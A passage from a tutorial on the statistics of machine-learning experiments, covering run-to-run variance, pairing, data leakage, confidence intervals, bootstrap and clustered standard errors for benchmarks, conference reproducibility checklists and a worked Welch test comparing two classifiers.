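Varying more sources of randomness between runs makes the average score more certain, although it makes the individual scores look noisier. Suppose a single score has variance $\sigma^2$, of which the initial weights cause 20%, the data split 50% and the hyperparameter search 30%. (Real sources don't add up so neatly, but varying more of them still helps.) If a team varies only the initial weights, the runs share the other 80% of the variance, and the average of 100 runs still has a variance of 0.802$\sigma^2$. If it also draws a new split for each run, the variance falls to 0.307$\sigma^2$. If it repeats the search for each run as well, the variance falls to 0.01$\sigma^2$.

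The team that varies only the weights will also think it has done best. Its scores lie close together, and if it treats them as independent, it will calculate a standard deviation for the average that is about 20 times too small.

### One hyperparameter search or a hundred

Few teams have enough computing time to repeat the hyperparameter search for every run. Bouthillier and colleagues measured the loss from searching only once, on the same five tasks they had used to compare sources of variation. In their *ideal estimator*, every run gets its own data split, seeds and hyperparameter search. With 200 trials per search, 100 runs take 20,000 trainings. A second estimator searches once and reuses the chosen values in all 100 runs, which takes 300 trainings. The ideal estimator took 1,070 hours and the second took 21.

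They tried three versions of the cheap estimator, each costing the same, and repeated each one 20 times with different starting choices to see how much its answer moved. They then worked out how many ideal runs would give an equally certain average:

| What varies between the 100 cheap runs | Equivalent number of ideal runs |
|---|---|
| initial weights only | about 2 on the most favourable task |
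| data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| everything except the hyperparameter search | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

The usual practice in the field was to vary only the initial weights, but a hundred such runs gave an estimate at most about as precise as two complete runs, each with its own hyperparameter search. The initial weights cause only a small part of the variation, so most of the randomness is still shared between runs. Bouthillier and colleagues broke down the errors and found that varying more sources sharply reduced the correlation between runs. The bias from searching for hyperparameters only once stayed about the same whichever sources were varied. This bias arises because the search finds values that suit one particular data split and seed, and those values may suit others less well.

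Bouthillier and colleagues recommend varying everything except the search. This is good advice for anyone who can search only once, but how much computing time it saves depends heavily on the task. By their figures, 100 runs that share one search take about 21 hours, as do two ideal runs. Where the 100 runs are only as precise as two ideal ones, sharing the search saves no time, though 100 runs will reveal occasional failures that two would probably miss. The 100 runs came close to the precision of 100 ideal runs only on the protein-binding task, and Bouthillier and colleagues suspect this is because the search mattered little there.

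A longer search would probably not help. In most cases, the standard deviation between independent searches stopped changing before the 50th trial.

### Larger test sets and repeated splits

Retraining on a fixed split does not reduce the variation due to the choice of test examples. If the algorithm makes no random choices, rerunning it on the same split does not reduce the variation at all.

A larger test set reduces the noise in a reported result, but labelled data may be scarce. Researchers can instead redraw the split for each run, so that different items serve as test data each time. This takes no more training than using a new seed on a fixed split. Eve and colleagues measured the benefit as a *sample gain*, which is how many times larger a single test set would have to be to give an equally steady estimate. In simulations with 200 splits, the gain was about 5 for a simple linear method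 and 15 for one that draws random features at every fit. On real data (tissue images and restaurant-style reviews rated from one to five stars), the gain reached about 11 after 20 splits.

These gains are larger than the usual rule of thumb predicts. With a fifth of the data held out, each item serves as test data once after five splits, and many researchers stop there. Eve and colleagues found that the gain was still rising at that point in every setting they tried. They also found a way to predict it. After three to five splits, a researcher can calculate how strongly the errors of different trained models agree on the test items they have in common, and multiply this by the share of data held out. Call the result $\omega$ (omega). The gain from $K$ splits is then roughly

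$$G_K \approx \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\,\omega}$$

This is the reciprocal of the correlated-runs formula. If $\omega$ is 0.25, a hundred splits give a gain of 3.9. If $\omega$ is high after three splits, the researcher can stop adding splits.

Repeated splits can also reveal occasional failures. Eve and colleagues compared two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on the reviews. BERT had the slightly better average because XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed badly, but a single split put BERT ahead in only 24% of repetitions. Averaging over 20 splits raised this to 56%, which is still close to chance.

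### Pairing two methods

Researchers who compare two methods care about the difference between the scores, and can make it more certain without making either average more certain. For methods A and B,

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

The variance of the difference between two methods' scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, which is positive if method A tends to score well in the runs where method B does. *Pairing* means deliberately running both methods under the same random conditions. If a team trains both on the same split, an easy test set raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of that effect. Suppose both methods have a standard deviation of 0.4 points. With separate splits, the difference has a variance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. With shared splits and a correlation of 0.75 between the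 scores, the variance is 0.08, so the team needs a quarter as many runs to estimate the difference with the same precision.

Pairing is legitimate if both methods run under the same conditions and those conditions don't favour either one. The team should draw a new split for each pair of runs, because a comparison on one split applies only to that split. It also has to analyse the differences pair by pair, and a later section gives a numerical example.

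Pairing seeds reduces variance more when the two systems' outcomes are more strongly correlated across seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Udit Sharma, 2025) tested this in a single simulator, comparing two government policies in an economy where the households and the government learn by trial and error. Across 22 shared seeds, the two policies' outcomes had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the paired analysis put the change in wealth inequality between −0.052 and −0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring the pairing widened the range to between −0.097 and 0.018, which includes no change. Sharma attributes the correlation to each seed steering the learning towards one of a few tax regimes, whichever policy was in force.

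Giving methods A and B the same seed often doesn't pair their runs. If they have different architectures, the same random numbers initialize unrelated weights. The two programs can also use random numbers in different orders. If A draws one extra number at the start, all its later draws shift by one, and A and B get different data splits. Krishnamachari's remedy is to generate the shared material once per seed, give both methods the same copy, and give each method a separate generator for its internal choices. For a classifier, this means saving the split to a file.

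Starting two methods from identical weights may not make their scores vary together. A tiny change to one weight can make two copies of a network diverge, so methods with different learning rates will probably lose any shared effect of their starting weights just as fast. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing runs when in doubt, because a useless pairing does little harm. But Sharma adds that pairing makes the measured difference between methods less certain if their scores are negatively correlated.

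### Using training logs to sharpen a comparison

Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, tried to get more information out of runs that researchers have already paid for. Training programs log many figures as they go, including the *validation loss*, the error on examples set aside for monitoring. If runs with an unusually high loss early on tend to finish with lower accuracy, part of the final scatter is predictable, and a researcher can subtract it:

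$$Y^{\text{adj}} = Y - \theta\,(X - \bar{X})$$

The adjusted accuracy of a run is $Y - \theta(X - \bar{X})$, where $Y$ is its final accuracy, $X$ is its validation loss a third of the way through training, $\bar{X}$ is the average of $X$ over the runs, and $\theta$ is the slope relating $Y$ to $X$. If $X$ and $Y$ have correlation $r$, the adjustment can remove up to a fraction $r^2$ of the variance in $Y$. Huang estimated the slope separately for each model, since a pooled slope could remove part of the real difference between models, and adjusted each run with a slope estimated from other runs. The reported difference was still the difference between the unadjusted averages, and only its uncertainty changed.

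The experiment covered three architectures on three image datasets, with 50 runs for each of the nine combinations. With all 50 runs, the adjustment narrowed the confidence interval (the range that should contain the true difference) in eight of nine comparisons, by 1.9% to 8.8%. The largest reduction is about what ten extra runs would achieve. With only ten runs per model, the adjustment widened the interval in all nine comparisons, because ten runs are too few to estimate the slope well.

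An automatic search of the logs for the figure that best predicted accuracy increased the variance in six of the nine combinations. Each combination had between 672 and 1,719 candidate figures, so some would match the final scores by chance. Huang therefore recommends choosing the figure before the comparison.

Few researchers will benefit much from the method as it stands. Hardly anyone trains a model 50 times, and the smallest difference between two of Huang's models was one point, while the uncertainty was already below 0.1 without adjustment. In a check that compared each model with itself, the adjusted analysis found a false difference 5.2% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%, but 7.1% of the time for one combination. Researchers also can't use the validation loss for the adjustment if they used validation results to decide which version of the network to keep.

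### Errors that more runs leave in place

In the notation for systematic shifts, the average difference between two methods is

$$\bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (D_A - D_B) + (\bar{\varepsilon}_A - \bar{\varepsilon}_B)$$

Averaging, new splits, pairing and training logs address random variation. If researchers have treated one method better than the other, the comparison is biased, and a larger experiment only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

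Unequal tuning is a common cause of variation in reported results. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (2026) compares a hierarchical network design with a rival. When both used the same hyperparameters, the rival led by 0.199 on a measure of prediction error in a test over several seeds. When each design got its own search over eight settings, the hierarchical one led by 0.235. Running more seeds under the shared settings would only have confirmed the rival's lead, because those settings suited it better. The search used a single seed, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

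Giving both methods the same number of trials is fairer, but the winner may depend on that number, called the search budget. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports that some training algorithms overtake another only when the search budget is larger. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which tests algorithms that learn which actions to take, the choice of hyperparameters caused more variation than the seed in 92% of cases. Most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took more trials to settle. A claim that A beats B should therefore state the search budget.

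The other common cause is *data leakage*, in which information from the test data reaches the training process. Ankit Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, introduced one error at a time into 600 experiments on tables of data, each alongside a clean version with the same split and model. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, did something similar on 2,047 datasets. Both measured the effect on AUC, the ranking score from the flight-delay experiment:

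| Error | Average gain in AUC (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best of ten seeds | 4.5 | Roth |
| Choosing between models by their test scores | 4.0 | Roth |
| Replacing a category with its average outcome, test rows included | 2.4 | Ankit Sharma |
| Choosing input columns with the help of the test labels | 1.9 | Ankit Sharma |
| Copying 20% of the test rows into the training data | 1.5 | Ankit Sharma |
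| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.8 | Roth |
| Rescaling the columns before splitting the data | about 0 | both |

Reporting the best seed turns random variation into an upward bias. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and every team that reports its best run inflates its score in this way. Roth found that the effect had vanished by 5,000 rows of data, because scores vary less by chance on a larger test set. The gain from choosing models by their test scores also shrank, but not to zero.

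Pairing doesn't cancel leakage, because some methods benefit from it more than others. In Ankit Sharma's experiments, copied test rows raised the AUC of random forests, which can memorise individual rows, by 2.55 points, but raised that of logistic regression by only 0.65. Comparing the two on the same contaminated splits would unfairly favour the forest by about 1.9 points, however many splits the researcher averaged.

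Data leakage has misled researchers in many fields. In civil war prediction, researchers believed that complex models did far better than logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) re-examined this work in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. After correcting the errors, they found that the complex models were not substantively better. Princeton University's running list of affected papers, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024.

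Tuning on the test set is hard to resist when only one exists. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that all 40 models it examined overfit the test data within 30 trials. In one check on newly collected images, the settings tuned on the test set did no better than those tuned properly.

To prevent these errors, the team splits the data first and works out every later step, including rescaling and the choice of columns, from the training part alone. Each method then gets the same search budget on validation data, and nobody looks at the test scores until all the choices are final. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison of training algorithms, similarly recommends pairing the starting weights, equalising the tuning, and freezing the test evaluation.

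## Stating the precision of a result

The team with the image classifier has made all its choices and wants to publish a score for its method, now called method A. It trains method A five times, with new seeds for every random choice in training, and tests each trained model on the same 1,000 images. The scores are 91.2, 90.8, 91.5, 91.0 and 91.5.

The five runs average 91.2. The squared differences from the average add up to 0.38, so the standard deviation between runs is √(0.38/4), or 0.31 points. Dividing this by the square root of the number of runs gives the *standard error*, the uncertainty of the average, which is 0.31/√5, or 0.14 points. A 95% *confidence interval* for the average is 90.8 to 91.6.

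| Number | Value | What it measures | With more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.31 | how far a single run typically lands from the average | settles near a fixed value |
| Standard error | 0.14 | how far an average of five runs typically lands from the method's true average | shrinks towards zero |
| 95% confidence interval | 90.8 to 91.6 | a range for the method's true average | narrows |

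The 95% means that if many teams each trained method A five times and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average. It does not mean that 95% of runs will score between 90.8 and 91.6. To predict the score of a single new run, the team needs a *prediction interval*, which is wider and is calculated in a later section.

All five trained models were tested on the same 1,000 images, so the interval is only for method A's true average on those images. It doesn't include the test-set noise of about 0.9 points.

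### What "91.2 ± 0.3" leaves out

Many papers would report method A as "91.2 ± 0.3" and stop there. The lecture notes in University of Edinburgh's *Error bars* warn students that they will meet several different "standard deviations" in reports, and the standard error is one of them. The choice matters a great deal to a reader who wants to know how well the team has pinned down the average:

| If 0.3 is | The 95% confidence interval is |
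|---|---|
| the standard deviation of five runs | 90.8 to 91.6, for the method |
| the standard deviation of three runs | 90.5 to 91.9, for the method |
| the standard error from five runs | 90.4 to 92.0, for the method |
| half the width of a 95% confidence interval | 90.9 to 91.5, for the method |
| the test-set noise of one trained model on 10,000 images | 90.6 to 91.8, for that trained model only |

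AI companies often leave the precision of their results unclear when they publish benchmark charts. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, found that when companies draw error bars at all, they usually draw one standard error on each side and often don't label them. Scale AI labelled the bars on its leaderboard only as a "range". Anthropic wrote that it had computed some bars by bootstrap sampling, but didn't say whether they showed a standard error or a confidence interval. Arawjo found only one report with 95% confidence intervals, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

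An error bar of one standard error on each side contains the true value only about 68% of the time, or about 63% with five runs. Arawjo argues that readers assume the bar almost certainly contains it. Labeling the bar and giving the number of runs is enough to prevent this confusion. Both the standard deviation and the confidence interval are worth reporting.

### Why three runs give a wide interval

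If the team knew the true standard deviation between runs, its 95% interval could be the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. But the team has only an estimate from five scores. Sometimes the five scores happen to be close together, which makes the estimate too small and an interval based on 1.96 too narrow.

*Student's t-distribution* corrects for this. It describes how far the average strays from the truth, measured in estimated standard errors, if the scores follow a bell curve. It looks like a bell curve with more of its area in the tails, and the fewer the runs, the heavier the tails. The interval becomes

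$$\bar{Y} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ runs and $t_{n-1}$ is the multiplier that keeps 95% of the distribution inside. The subscript $n-1$, the number of *degrees of freedom*, counts how many independent differences from the average the runs supply. For five runs the multiplier is 2.78, and 2.78 × 0.14 gives the 0.38 on either side of method A's average.

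With the same standard deviation of 0.31, the interval changes with the number of runs as follows:

| Runs | Standard error | Multiplier | Interval (average ±) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 12.71 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 4.30 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 2.78 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.26 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 2.05 | 0.12 |

Going from five runs to three raises the standard error by less than a third but doubles the width of the interval, mostly because three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The team's first three scores alone would have given an interval of 90.3 to 92.0. Krishnamachari recommends at least ten runs and calls 30 comfortable.

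Some papers use 1.96 to compute confidence intervals regardless of the number of runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) clearly explains that the standard deviation and the confidence interval serve different purposes, then gives the interval formula with 1.96. For method A, that formula yields 90.9 to 91.5. If the scores are normally distributed, intervals computed this way contain the true average about 88% of the time with five scores and about 81% with three.

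### The bootstrap

The t-distribution assumes scores that roughly follow a bell curve and a summary that is a plain average. For lopsided scores, or for a median or a ratio, researchers often use the bootstrap, the resampling technique that Bouthillier and colleagues applied to training data. Here the team applies it to the scores:

1. Draw five scores at random from the five it has, putting each one back after drawing it.
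2. Calculate the average, or whatever summary it wants to report.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

For method A this gives an interval from about 91.0 to 91.4, which is much narrower than the 90.8 to 91.6 from the t-distribution, but the extra precision is not real. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, point out that the bootstrap understates the variance of an average of $n$ runs by the factor $(n-1)/n$, so the variance is too low by a fifth at five runs and by half at two. The bootstrap also ignores the error in the estimated standard deviation. If two equally good methods get two runs each and the noise from test items is negligible, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval for the difference between them contains the true value, zero, only two times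 in three.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons because it assumes less about the shape of the score distribution, but advises researchers to look at the distribution and switch to the t-distribution where its assumptions hold. Five runs are too few to show the shape reliably, and the bootstrap only resamples those runs, so it can't account for bad results that none of them produced. The t-interval is therefore safer for a plain average of a handful of runs.

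### One score for many tasks

The bootstrap is more useful for a score that summarises many tasks. Reinforcement-learning researchers often test a method on dozens of video games, rescale each game's score so that 0 means random play and 1 means an average human player, and report the median over the games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) examined how reliable these medians are.

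Agarwal and colleagues ran five published algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows a program only two to three hours of play per game. Earlier papers had mostly reported three or five runs. The researchers repeatedly drew small sets from their 100 runs to see what a paper with that few would have found. Some published medians were far above or below what the algorithm would give on average, and one algorithm that looked worse than another in the published results was probably better. Researchers would have needed about 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement in the median.

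Agarwal and colleagues recommended a *stratified* bootstrap for calculating confidence intervals. The researcher separately resamples each game's runs with replacement, calculates the summary over all games, and repeats this many times. Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores to draw from. The team checked the method against 200 runs of one algorithm and found that the intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

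Agarwal and colleagues also proposed replacing the median, which depends on the scores of at most two games. A method could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. A few games with very high scores can dominate the mean. The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of all scores and averages the rest, which would be the middle 130 of the 260. It gave much narrower intervals than the median. To show more than one number, they suggest plotting the share of runs that exceeded each possible score, because the order of the algorithms in their own comparisons on a larger Atari benchmark changed with the choice of summary.

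Their bootstrap resamples runs but not games, so its interval applies only to those 26 games. Tests of AI agents have more levels at which to resample. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for agents that operate phone apps. Each app has several scenarios, each scenario has several configurations (different data, colours or starting screens), and the agent attempts each configuration several times. Scenarios within an app share menus and buttons, so successes tend to cluster, and an interval that treats every attempt as independent is far too narrow. Within each app, D'Oro and colleagues resample scenarios, then configurations, then attempts, but they keep the list of apps fixed because they chose the apps deliberately.

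The usual formula for the standard error of a success rate, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is unreliable when attempts are few. An agent that succeeds three times out of three gets a standard error of zero. The 95% *Wilson interval*, which uses an adjusted version of the formula, runs from 44% to 100%.

### Benchmarks for language models

Most language-model benchmarks are lists of questions, and researchers usually run a single finished model on them. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions as a random sample from an imaginary, much larger set of similar questions. The standard error of the score is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions. Miller suggests printing the standard error in brackets under every score, along with the number of questions. The bootstrap is unnecessary for a plain average over many questions.

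Like the test-set formula, this one gives too small a value if the questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Miller's solution is the *clustered standard error*, which social scientists developed. With many questions, it amounts to

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar{s}$ is the average over all $n$ questions and $c$ stands for a passage. For each passage, the formula adds up how far its questions lie above or below the average. If the questions are unrelated, these differences mostly cancel. If they rise and fall together, the sum is large and so is the standard error. On DROP, Miller got a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, against 0.44 from the simple formula. On a set of school mathematics problems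 translated into several languages, the clustered figure was 1.88 times as large, and on another reading test only 1.10 times.

The formula for correlated runs can also be used to estimate this correction in advance. If the test items come in groups of $m$ whose scores have correlation $\rho$, the variance is multiplied by $1 + \rho(m-1)$. In the earlier example of ten frames from each of 100 videos, a correlation of 0.5 within each video would multiply the variance by 5.5 and raise the noise from the test set from 0.9 points to 2.1.

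#### Asking each question several times

A language model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Let $x_i$ be the chance that it gets question $i$ right. If the researcher asks every question $K$ times and averages the answers to each, the variance of the final score is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\text{E}[x(1-x)]}{K}\right)$$

The first term comes from the choice of questions, some of which are harder than others, and the second from randomness in each answer, so repetition shrinks only the second. In Miller's example, where the chances $x_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 divided by $K$. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repetitions cuts it by more than two thirds.

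The researcher has to average the answers to each question before calculating the standard error. For 100 such questions with ten answers each, the correct standard error is 3.2 points, but treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives 1.6. Krishnamachari described the same mistake with data packets from one simulation.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove luck, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. In the same example, for questions with two possible answers, the model would always get a question right if its chance was above one half and always get it wrong otherwise. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and more repetitions can't reduce it. It can also change the average score. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, setting the temperature to 0 raises the average from 2/3 to 3/4.

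#### Guidance since 2024

Researchers have mostly extended Miller's approach since then. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues' *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026, recommends mixed-effects models like those Hagmann and colleagues used, because they estimate how hard each question is as well as how accurate the AI model is. According to ExecutiveGov, the report distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. Miller's standard error is for generalized accuracy. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that Miller's formulas for comparing two models are special cases of one such mixed-effects model. The mixed-effects model must be set up carefully, and the paper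 reports that the first attempt got its structure wrong.

Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, tests designed for a 5% false-positive rate produce false positives 8–12% of the time.

Many agent benchmarks are in that range. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tests each model on 15 tasks, five times per task. Its intervals come from resampling whole tasks, with each task's five attempts kept together. Intervals calculated over single attempts would have been about 1.5 times narrower. With so few tasks, the study describes its intervals as approximate and uses them only to describe this set of tasks.

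*evalci* (2026) packages these calculations in a Python library. It claims no new statistics, arguing that researchers lacked a tested tool. Official advice is still at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on draft guidance until 31 March 2026, NIST wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

### When the team can afford only one training run

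Suppose training takes months and the team can pay for only one run of method A, which scores 91.2%. The team can't estimate the standard deviation between runs from that one score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote".

The team can still calculate an interval by resampling the test images or by using the test-set formula. With 1,000 images, the interval is 89.4 to 93.0. It describes the one trained model's accuracy on similar images and leaves out how much another run would differ. This omission matters more with a larger test set. With 100,000 images, the interval would shrink to about 0.18 points on each side. If the true accuracy of trained models varies from run to run by 0.3 points, an interval that narrow would contain the method's average less than half the time. The 1,000-image interval would contain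 it about 94% of the time, but only because the noise from the images is much larger than the difference between runs.

Knopov and Shvai measured the effect on comparisons by simulating two methods with identical average performance. They trained each method two to 12 times and scored all the trained models on the same 4,000 images, half of a familiar kind and half unfamiliar. The score was the AUC for ranking unfamiliar images above familiar ones. They then calculated 95% intervals for the difference between the methods by resampling only the images, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times for each setting.

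When the standard deviation between runs was one point of AUC, these intervals contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, whether there were 2 runs or 12. More runs made the estimated difference more accurate, but they also narrowed the interval, so it missed the true difference just as often. Resampling runs as well as images raised the figure to about 84% with two runs and to 94–95% with five to eight. When the runs hardly differed, the same procedure was too cautious, and its intervals contained the true difference 98–100% of the time. The simulations use idealised scores, so the 53% shows that a common practice can be unreliable, but it can't be used to correct a published interval.

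Knopov and Shvai stress that resampling images alone is correct for a different question, namely which of two particular trained models is better. A team with one run can therefore still make several claims:

- This trained model scores 91.2% on this test set, with an interval for similar images.
- This trained model does better than another particular trained model on these images.
- The method can produce a model this good, since it has done so once.

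A team that has run method A only once can't claim an average for it, or claim that it beats a rival by a few tenths of a point. If the team can run a smaller version five times, or another group has published the standard deviation for a similar method, the team can report that figure next to its single score and say that it has assumed the same standard deviation. Readers can then see that two single runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 will often differ by half a point through luck alone.

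### What conferences ask for

Conferences have pressed for this information mainly through checklists that authors fill in when they submit a paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, first tried one on the final versions of its 2018 papers. Pineau and colleagues report that it became compulsory for all submissions in 2019. Authors had to state whether they had included the exact number of evaluation runs, "clearly defined error bars", and a description of results with an average and a measure of variation.

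A later version, McGill University's *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist*, also includes the number of training runs. This number matters because one trained model can be evaluated many times. The *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) of ACL, a major language processing conference, included the number of training and evaluation runs, as well as summary statistics such as the mean and variance for any result involving several experiments. The AAAI conference also introduced a checklist in 2021.

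The NeurIPS question has grown over time. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, traces the changes. In 2021 the list simply asked whether authors had reported error bars, for instance with respect to the random seed. In 2023 it began to accept other information about statistical significance as well, and in 2024 it added a paragraph of detailed instructions. In the current version, NeurIPS (2026) asks for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments behind a paper's main claims. Authors should state:

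- which sources of variation the error bars capture, such as the data split or the initial weights
- how they calculated the bars, and under what assumptions
- whether the bars show the standard deviation or the standard error

Error bars may show one standard error if the authors label them. The instructions also warn against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as a negative error rate.

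Papers submitted to NeurIPS without its checklist face rejection before review. Authors may still answer "No" to the question about error bars if they justify it, and NeurIPS gives excessive computation as an example of a proper justification. This is reasonable for a paper about one model that takes a great deal of computation, provided that the paper makes no claim about the method's average result. The checklist does not state this condition explicitly.

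Recht objects to statistics of this kind altogether, arguing that they are arbitrary rules for getting approval, that nobody has shown they improve papers, and that the field's major advances came from researchers' intuitions. Recht also finds it odd that NeurIPS asks for details about normal approximations but does not require code. For a mathematics benchmark with 15 questions, Recht recommends just reading the answers, because a machine that solves even one such problem is interesting.

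That last point is right about claims of ability, which one success can establish. It does not apply to claims that one method scores higher than another, which most benchmark tables are meant to support. The evidence that checklists work is indeed thin. Pineau and colleagues wrote that they had no conclusive evidence that the checklist affected the quality of papers, and only 34% of reviewers in 2019 found the answers useful for judging a submission.

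### How many authors comply

The earliest figures come from a survey of 50 reinforcement learning papers published in 2018 at NeurIPS and two other leading conferences, presented in *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Pineau and Sinha, 2019). Of these papers, 90% gave all the hyperparameters of the proposed method, 55% linked to code, and 5%, or two or three papers, applied a significance test.

On the checklist for NeurIPS 2019, authors answered that they had clearly defined error bars in 49% of submissions, that they had not in 15%, and that the question did not apply in 36%. Pineau and colleagues found the last figure surprising, because only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical and, for 87%, authors answered that they had clearly defined the statistics they reported. At least a quarter of submissions therefore seem to have contained experiments for which the authors thought error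 bars irrelevant.

| Papers | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50 reinforcement-learning papers, 2018 | 5% applied a significance test | Pineau and Sinha |
| NeurIPS submissions, 2019 | 49% of authors reported clearly defined error bars | Pineau and Sinha |
| 445 papers on AI benchmarks | 16% ran any statistical test | Arawjo |

The rows measure different things in different kinds of papers, so they don't show a trend. The 2019 figure is probably also the most flattering, because it comes from the authors' own answers, and Pineau and colleagues list the accuracy of those answers as an open question. McDermott and colleagues, who read the papers themselves, found a lower share for general machine-learning papers.

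### A complete report in one sentence

Krishnamachari contrasts two ways of reporting an experiment on scheduling jobs in a computer system. The weak version includes only the new scheduler's 60% cut in average waiting time, which could reflect a real gain, one lucky seed or an unrealistic workload. The strong version is longer because it includes the limits of the claim, with the number of seeds (30), the four workloads, the range of improvement across them (63–92%), the statistical test, and the kind of job for which the advantage shrinks.

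For method A, the same standard leads to a sentence like this:

> Method A correctly labelled an average of 91.2% of the same 1,000 test images over five training runs (91.2%, 90.8%, 91.5%, 91.0% and 91.5%). The standard deviation between runs was 0.31 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the average on these images, from the t-distribution, was 90.8% to 91.6%. Each run used new seeds for the initial weights, data order and augmentation. All runs used the same data split and the hyperparameters from a single search.

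## Deciding from repeated runs whether two methods differ

The team now wants to know whether another classifier, method B, beats method A. The team gives B a hyperparameter search of the same size as A's, trains it five times with new seeds on the same data split, and tests each trained model on the same 1,000 images.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
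| Method A | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 91.2 | 0.31 |
| Method B | 91.9 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.25 |

B is 0.4 points ahead on average, but luck could account for some or all of that.

### Testing the difference between two averages

The *Welch test* divides the difference between two averages by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{Y}_B - \bar{Y}_A}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}} = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.095/5 + 0.065/5}} = \frac{0.4}{0.18} = 2.24$$

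The team compares this value with a t-distribution. Because the two methods may have different variances, the degrees of freedom come from a formula:

$$\nu = \frac{(s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1} + \dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}} \approx 7.7$$

The result is a *p-value* of 0.057. If the two methods had the same true average, a difference of 0.4 or more in either direction would occur about 5.7% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference *significant* if the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not quite significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.82, which includes zero.

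The 0.05 cutoff is only a convention. If B's fifth trained model had labelled one more image correctly, the p-value would have been 0.049. The interval would hardly have moved, which is a good reason to publish it with the p-value.

A significance test gives the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, assuming the two methods are equal. Researchers want the probability of a hypothesis given their data. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) treats this mismatch as the most serious fault of significance testing. A p-value of 0.057, for example, does not mean that B has a 94.3% chance of being the better method.

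The result also applies only to this data split and these 1,000 images, which may happen to suit B.

The t-test assumes independent runs whose scores roughly follow a bell curve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* split ten runs of one algorithm, differing only in their seeds, into two groups of five. A t-test over the whole course of training gave a p-value of 0.0016. If the assumptions had held, a p-value that low would occur in about one in 600 such comparisons, so they probably did not hold. *How Many Random Seeds?* also warns that a test's stated error rates are inaccurate when its assumptions are violated.

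### When the runs come in pairs

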